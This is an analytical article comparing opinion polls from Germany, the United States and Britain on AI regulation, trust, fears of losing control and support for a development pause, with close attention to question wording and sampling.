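In spring 2025, 56 percent of Bitkom's respondents wanted Germany to loosen AI regulation to become more competitive. By October, 83 percent of the TÜV-Verband's respondents considered regulation necessary. If opinion did not change in those six months, at least 39 percent of Germans agreed with both statements, or about 70 percent of those who wanted looser rules.

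Most of the apparent conflict arises because the two bodies asked different questions. The TÜV-Verband asked whether AI needs regulation at all, and Bitkom asked whether Germany should have less of it. Someone can support regulating AI and still think Germany's rules are too strict.

The wording widened the gap between the answers further, because one statement linked regulation to responsible development and the other linked looser regulation to economic success. Bitkom's respondents also took AI's economic importance seriously, since 67 percent regarded it as the most important technology of the future (Bitkom, 2026).

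The TÜV-Verband's 2025 poll shows how much the subject matters, because it asked about several effects of regulation:

| Effect of European AI regulation | Percent who agreed |
|---|---|
| I feel better protected from the risks of AI | 62 |
| Clear rules and standards promote innovation in Europe | 47 |
| It slows technological development | 33 |
| It helps Europe compete with the United States and China | 28 |

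The only benefit mentioned in Bitkom's statement is competitiveness, the area where regulation has the fewest supporters. If the statement had been about protection, there might well have been no majority for looser rules.

But wording may not explain everything. A third of respondents thought regulation slows technology down, which is a substantive objection. Others may have supported looser rules because they associate any German regulation with paperwork. To measure the effect of the wording, one institute would have to ask random halves of the same sample the two versions, as Pew did with telephone and web interviews. Until then, neither majority reliably shows whether Germans find the AI Act too strict, and most of them had not heard of it half a year before Bitkom's poll.

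### Did worry jump in autumn 2026?

Several figures in the latest edition are far above those of the year before. In 2025, 79 percent feared incalculable risks from AI. In autumn 2026, 90 percent saw risks that nobody can currently assess. The margin of error for this change is only about 3 points. TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* repeated the 2025 figure in September 2026. ZNetwork gives it as 97 percent, apparently with the digits swapped.

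The figures for fear of losing control of AI, 49 and 81 percent, cannot safely be compared, though they suggest a much larger rise. ZNetwork describes the 49 percent as people convinced that humanity will lose control of AI. Neiss describes the 81 percent as people who fear that AI systems could escape human control. Many people who think this could happen would not predict that it will.

Support for independent tests rose from 80 percent in 2025 to 94 percent in 2026, but here too the statement changed, from AI systems in general to only high-risk systems. Someone who sees no need to test a translation program could reject the 2025 statement and accept the 2026 one.

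The increase in worry about unknown risks is the best evidence of a real change, if Forsa kept the wording the same. It also fits Bitkom's results. The share of people who saw AI as an opportunity had already fallen in the spring, and in November 92 percent wanted an off switch for all AI systems.

The 2026 edition is less useful for showing what people would prioritise. Almost everyone agreed with almost everything: 95 percent considered a duty to report serious AI safety incidents important, 92 percent feared a sharp rise in cyberattacks, 91 percent wanted new tests after major updates, and 88 percent worried that a few providers would gain too much influence. None of these statements included a drawback. A question that made people choose was more informative. Asked whom they trusted most to test AI safety reliably, 55 percent chose independent testing organisations and 6 percent chose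 the manufacturers.

This result suits the interests of an association of testing companies, but it does not seem to be an artifact of the questionnaire. In 2021, 55 percent said that manufacturers should bear a big responsibility for the safety of AI products, according to Statista's *How big should the responsibility of the following parties be* (2021). The two polls suggest that people want manufacturers to be responsible for safety but not to be the ones who check it.

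The 73 percent support for voluntary certificates deserves more caution because TÜV-Verband published it on 26 November 2026 in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, which announced the regular start of its members' own certification programme in 2027. Support for a voluntary seal is also 21 points lower than for compulsory tests of high-risk systems, which is little evidence that people see the seal as a substitute.

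### Allensbach and acatech

The Allensbach Institute has no comparable trend data on AI risk. It reported to the federal government in 2018 and studied AI assistants for Deutsche Telekom in 2024, but these were separate studies for different clients. Each is useful as a supplement to other polls from around the same time.

The Institut für Demoskopie Allensbach's 2024 study, *Fast Food Wissen und virtuelle Liebe*, is mainly about what happens when people rely on AI assistants for information and conversation. Allensbach describes trust in them as limited for now, but also notes how convenient they are. This helps explain the TÜV-Verband's results, because if people use an assistant to save effort, use can rise by 28 points in two years without much more trust. People who distrust an assistant may therefore still rely on its wrong answers. The study also has a chapter on changes in cognitive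 abilities, which some users already notice. In the TÜV-Verband's 2025 poll, 26 percent had the impression that frequent use of AI made them think less.

acatech's TechnikRadar is a better check on the other series, because it asks about technology as a whole and has about twice as many respondents. The 2025 edition, for which Forsa surveyed 2,003 people online, focused on digital transformation and AI. acatech finds that general attitudes to technology have been stable since 2017. Bitkom's opportunity share rose by 20 points between 2017 and 2020, so that rise was probably about AI itself, or about Bitkom's questionnaire. Germans did not simply become fonder of technology.

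The TechnikRadar also finds that people accept AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker. This distinction resolves much of the tension in the TÜV-Verband's figures. People can welcome a chatbot that improves their letters and leaves them the final say, yet want strict tests for an AI system that can reject their job applications without giving them that say. The AI Act makes a similar distinction.

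The latest TechnikRadar, acatech's *What Germans think about technology* (2026), is a weaker test of opinion on AI because it focuses on security, at a time of wars, cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. Questions on these subjects may make people more anxious before they are asked about AI. The TechnikRadar is also not a fully independent check on the TÜV-Verband's polls, because Forsa carried out both. If Forsa's panel attracts people with unusual views on technology, both series will have the same error.

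### Rules for the whole world

In October 2026, Forsa also polled 1,000 people about worldwide rules for AI for the journal *Internationale Politik*. Seventy percent called such rules very important, and another 19 percent called them important. The 70 percent is the more interesting number because it excludes lukewarm supporters, whom most of the TÜV-Verband's headline figures include.

In 2018, Bitkom found 72 percent in favour of binding international agreements, so the idea was popular well before ChatGPT. The two results can't show whether support has grown, because one question was about importance and the other about agreement with a demand.

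Worldwide rules may appeal to people partly because they would bind American and Chinese companies too. Someone who worries about competitiveness therefore has less reason to oppose them than to oppose German or European rules. A person could consistently want Germany to loosen its own rules and the world to adopt common ones. Asking people how important worldwide rules are cannot show whether Germans would still want strict rules at home if the United States or China refused to join.

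## Germany compared with the United States and Britain

In spring 2025, 74 percent of Bitkom's respondents saw AI as more of an opportunity. That September, *Many Britons view AI as risk to economy, says Tony Blair thinktank* (Milmo, 2025) reported a British poll in which 20 percent saw AI as an opportunity for the economy and 38 percent saw it as a risk. The two polls are not directly comparable, because the British question was only about the economy and 42 percent of its more than 3,700 respondents gave neither answer, while Bitkom's question left hardly anyone in between.

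The gap is much smaller when Germans and Britons are asked the same question. *Public adoption sentiment feelings and regulatory demands on AI big tech* (English, Posthofen and colleagues, 2026) reports that YouGov asked people in both countries whether AI would be good or bad for economic growth. Optimists led by 5 points in Germany, while pessimists led by 10 in Britain.

Two other surveys asked the same questions in Germany, Britain and the United States. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) presents Pew Research Center's results from 25 countries. The consulting firm EY (2025) surveyed 15,060 people in 15 countries, about 1,000 in each. The table gives the main results in percent.

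| Answer | Survey | Dates and samples | Germany | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Poushter and colleagues | January to April 2025; US June 2025, 5,023 people | 29 | 50 | 39 |
| Worried that AI becomes uncontrollable without human oversight | EY | December 2024 to February 2025; about 1,000 per country | 68 | 66 | 71 |
| Worried that people take false information from AI seriously | EY | the same | 70 | 75 | 80 |
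| Comfortable with AI predicting health problems | EY | the same | 39 | 49 | 49 |
| Trust their own country to regulate AI effectively | Poushter and colleagues | January to April 2025; US March 2025, 3,605 people | 70 | 44 | 57 |
| Trust the EU to do so | Poushter and colleagues | the same | 71 | 43 | 56 |
| Effective regulation matters more, even if it slows AI | English and colleagues | September to December 2025; Germany 1,001 people, Britain over 2,000 | 59 | 71 | 78 |

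### Germans worry less, but not about everything

On Pew's question, Germans are clearly the least worried of the three. Pew polled Germans and Britons by telephone, so a difference in method cannot explain the 10-point gap between them. Most comparisons with the United States are less reliable, because Pew's American panel answers online or by telephone. Judging by Pew's experiment with the two methods, this difference could explain part of the 21-point gap between Germans and Americans, but hardly all of it.

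Germans are not enthusiastic either. Only 17 percent were more excited than concerned, and 53 percent felt both equally. In Bitkom's survey, conducted partly in the same weeks, 74 percent called AI an opportunity when they had to choose, so most of that group must have mixed feelings or worse.

EY's results on losing control of AI give a different order, with Germans between Americans and Britons, though their distance from each is within the margin of error of about 4 points. Pew asked people to weigh their hopes against their fears, while EY asked whether a single danger worried them. Somebody who expects AI to do more good than harm can still worry about it escaping human oversight. In EY's results on false information, Germans are again the least worried.

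More recent figures show a large gap between Germany and Britain. In an online survey of 32 countries in spring 2026, the polling company Ipsos (2026) found that 41 percent of Germans said products and services using AI made them nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports a figure of 62 percent for Britain. Thirty-seven percent of Germans and 29 percent of Britons were excited by such products. In an official British survey in June 2026, ONS (2026) found that 41 percent of respondents did not think AI could have a positive impact on their lives.

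Why Germans are less worried is uncertain, but experience with AI does not explain it well. About a third of Germans use AI at least once a week in their private lives, compared with 37 percent of Americans and 23 percent of Britons, which puts Germany between the two more worried countries. Having heard less about AI does not explain it either, since 51 percent of Germans in Pew's survey had heard or read a lot about it, 10 points more than in Britain.

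Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* offers another explanation, that many people on the continent have not formed a view. It puts the share of Germans who are neutral or undecided at 41 percent. YouGov (2025) found the same share in Germany in September 2025, but this supports the explanation only weakly, because the American share a month earlier was 36 percent. The main difference was among people with an opinion, with 31 percent of Germans feeling positive about AI and 29 percent negative, compared with 24 and 38 percent of Americans.

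English and colleagues see a pattern of pessimism across the English-speaking countries and suggest it may be an early warning for the EU. Australians and Canadians are more worried than Germans in Pew's survey. But so are Italians, who are as worried as Americans, and Greeks are only slightly less worried, so language or shared politics can't be the whole explanation.

Concern about AI varies less by age in the United States than in Germany. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, 47 percent were mainly concerned, compared with 54 percent of those aged 50 and over. In Germany the figures were 20 and 35 percent, so younger Americans were more likely to be mainly concerned than older Germans.

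### Trust in AI systems

Germans are less worried about AI, but they do not trust it more. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. KPMG (2025) reports that 66 percent of Germans used AI but only 32 percent were willing to trust the information it generates. Across the advanced economies, which include the United States and Britain, about two in five people trust AI systems. Germany is below that average, but the average does not show how much Americans or Britons trust AI.

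Germans are also reserved about using AI for personal matters. In EY's survey, they were 10 points less comfortable than Americans and Britons with AI that predicts health problems before they become serious. Twenty-six percent of Germans were comfortable having a basic consultation with an AI system instead of a human doctor, compared with 31 percent of Americans and 23 percent of Britons. Ipsos found in 2026 that 32 percent of Germans were comfortable with AI diagnosing illnesses and 24 percent with AI preselecting job applicants. Germany ranked near the bottom of the 32 countries on nearly all such uses.

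Yet 61 percent of Germans told YouGov in August 2025 that AI has had a positive impact on healthcare and medicine, compared with fewer than half of Americans. These answers are compatible if, as acatech found, Germans accept AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker.

The share of Germans who say they check AI's work depends almost entirely on the question. In EY's survey, 27 percent said they had to check results for accuracy, while Ipsos reports that 76 percent check them. But Ipsos asked whether people agreed with the statement "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work" and counted everyone who disagreed as checking, which could include people who never use AI. KPMG reports that 43 percent of Germans use AI tools without questioning the results. None of these figures reliably measures how many Germans check. The comparison with Britain is more consistent, since the British figure is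 2 points lower than the German one in both EY's survey (25 percent) and Ipsos's (74 percent).

### Trust in regulators

Of the topics in the table, Germans and Americans differ most on trust in regulators, with a gap of 26 points on trust in their own country to regulate AI and 28 points on trust in the EU. Although Britain has left the EU, 56 percent of Britons trust it to regulate AI. Only 33 percent of Germans trust the United States to regulate AI, and 23 percent trust China.

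In all three countries, this trust varies considerably with political views. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Among Germans with a favourable view of the far-right AfD, 43 percent trusted the EU, compared with 78 percent of other Germans. The equivalent figures in Britain were 46 percent among people with a favourable view of Reform UK and 63 percent among others.

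People who are excited about AI tend to trust regulators more, but that accounts for only part of the gap between countries. Among people who were mainly concerned about AI, 56 percent of Germans trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 47 percent of Britons.

Pew's German result is hard to reconcile with the TÜV-Verband's Forsa poll of October 2024, in which 68 percent had little or no trust that policy in Germany and Europe would limit the harms of AI through laws. A few months later, 70 percent told Pew they had at least some trust in Germany. Opinion is unlikely to have changed so quickly. Forsa asked about policy, which may make people think of politicians, while Pew asked about the country, which also has courts and authorities. Forsa's question also mentioned harm. The answer scales probably contributed too, since a mildly sceptical person could choose "some" trust in one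 poll and "little" in the other.

The 70 percent figure therefore does not reliably measure how much Germans trust their regulators in absolute terms. The gap with Britain is more reliable, because Pew asked people in both countries the same question by telephone.

Many Germans apparently trust the state to regulate AI even though they consider the existing rules insufficient or do not know of any. KPMG found that only about a third of Germans considered the existing rules sufficient, and 91 percent were not aware of any specific legal requirements for AI in Germany.

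### Slowing AI down

Germans are less willing than Americans or Britons to put regulation ahead of speed. YouGov asked people whether it is more important for governments to regulate effectively, "even if this slows down the development of AI", or for AI to develop freely, even if this means less regulation. In Germany, 59 percent chose regulation and 19 percent chose free development. The figures were 71 and 14 percent in the United States, and 78 and 8 percent in Britain.

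More Germans were undecided, but this explains only some of the difference. Among people who chose a side, 76 percent of Germans supported regulation, compared with 84 percent of Americans and 91 percent of Britons. Germans may see less need for new rules because they worry less, or because they already have the EU AI Act. The second explanation is doubtful, since most Germans had never heard of the law in late 2024. Some may think Germany has too much regulation in general.

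A year later YouGov asked Germans about a more drastic step, a temporary halt to the development of especially capable AI systems if experts seriously doubt that the risks can be controlled well enough. Sixty-four percent supported such a halt, 20 percent did not, and 17 percent did not know. YouGov surveyed 2,161 eligible voters between 11 and 14 September 2026 for SZ Dossier, a briefing service of the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), by the Protestant news agency epd, reports the results.

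The question asks what should happen if experts have serious doubts, not whether AI development should stop now. A respondent who thinks the experts are confident could answer yes without wanting any change today. Anyone who wants a pause regardless should also want one when experts have serious doubts, so 64 percent is probably near the upper limit of support for a pause without that condition. The word "temporary" also makes it easier to agree.

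The condition is also vague, because experts disagree and the question doesn't specify how many must have doubts. Some respondents probably thought it had already been met, perhaps because of the news. In the week the poll began, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that developers there believed the technology could destroy humanity, and that the company was taking considerable risks anyway. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had also recently called for slower development.

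No earlier poll used the same wording, so it is impossible to say how much the news raised support. The share against a pause, 20 percent, is almost the same as the 19 percent who preferred free development in 2025. The questions differ so much that this may be a coincidence, but the figures do not suggest that opposition collapsed.

Support for the pause crosses party lines, at 72 percent among Green voters, 70 percent among Social Democrats, 67 percent among Left Party voters, 63 percent among Christian Democrats and 61 percent among AfD supporters. The parties were further apart in 2025 on regulation that slows AI, which 76 percent of Green voters and 52 percent of AfD voters favoured. AfD supporters may find a conditional pause easier to accept because the question does not mention governments. More men than women opposed the pause (24 versus 16 percent), and support tended to be higher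 among older people.

Support for regulation was 71 percent in the United States and 78 percent in Britain. These figures make it likely that a conditional pause would be at least as popular in those countries as in Germany if the question were the same, but they do not measure support for a halt, because rules can slow development without stopping it. A question about banning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, would not measure support for a temporary halt either, because it would concern a system that does not yet exist and might ask about a permanent ban.

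### Fear of extinction

Bitkom found that 49 percent of Germans feared an AI could wipe out humanity, which looks high beside the American figures. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) showed 1,128 Americans a list of dangers and asked them to choose up to three that were "most likely to cause human extinction". "Robots / artificial intelligence" was chosen by 16 percent. Nuclear war came first with 55 percent, followed by climate change with 34 percent and a pandemic with 26 percent.

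These figures do not show that Germans are three times as afraid. Bitkom asked about AI on its own and about what it could do, while YouGov asked people to rank it against other disasters. An American who gives AI a 10 percent chance of ending humanity but thinks three other causes are more likely would not choose AI in the YouGov survey, but could easily agree with Bitkom's statement. The word "robots" may also have made the YouGov answer sound like science fiction, although the same list included a zombie apocalypse, which only 3 percent chose.

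YouGov put this question in nine countries, including Germany and Britain. On average, 13 percent chose AI, one percentage point fewer than chose bees dying out. The question measures which threats people put first, so it can't support English and colleagues' conclusion that the public seems unlikely to regard AI as an existential threat. It does show that AI was not among the leading fears for most people in summer 2025, more than a year before Bitkom's poll.

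More surprisingly, the two polls show opposite age patterns. In Bitkom's poll, the oldest respondents were the most afraid of extinction. In the American poll, 21 percent of people aged 18 to 29 chose AI, compared with 11 percent of those aged 65 and over. These groups are small (293 and 216 respondents), but the difference is larger than chance would explain. The difference in wording could be responsible here too, because older Americans might rank other dangers higher without being less afraid of AI. Still, the result fits Pew's finding that young Americans are nearly as concerned as older ones.

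EY's question about uncontrollable AI is more useful for comparing the three countries directly, although it does not mention extinction. The German figure of 68 percent is too close to the American and British figures to suggest that Germans are unusually afraid of the worst case.

### Changes since 2022

Ipsos has the longest series that covers both Germany and Britain after 2022. The company asks people whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The share who agreed rose by 12 points in Germany and by 5 in Britain between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The German share then fell from 49 to 37 percent within a year, which erased the increase.

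The Melbourne researchers found a less hopeful trend even before that fall. For 17 countries, including the United States and Britain, they compared their results with those of a survey from late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. In most of these countries, people had become less willing to rely on AI and thought it less trustworthy. More people were worried, and fewer thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Views on regulation hardly changed.

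The two series probably differ because they ask about different things. Ipsos asks about products and their drawbacks, while the Melbourne study asks about AI and its risks to society. A person who enjoys using a chatbot may rate it well in the Ipsos survey and still think that AI as a whole has become more dangerous. The countries also differ. In Brazil, the share who saw more benefits than risks fell from 71 to 44 percent, but a steep fall in one country is weak evidence about Germany.

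The German decline in the Ipsos series is well outside the margin of error of about 4 points, if the 2025 sample was also around 1,000. Excitement fell too, from 45 to 37 percent. Ipsos interviewed people between 20 March and 3 April 2026, weeks after Bitkom found a decline in the share of people who see AI as an opportunity. Bitkom's narrow result is more likely to be real because a second pollster, using different methods, also found the mood worsening.

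But nervousness fell from 46 to 41 percent, a change only slightly larger than chance would explain. Germans seem to have lost some enthusiasm for AI in early 2026 without becoming more afraid of it. Bitkom's question cannot distinguish lost enthusiasm from greater fear, because a person who no longer sees AI as an opportunity can only choose "danger".
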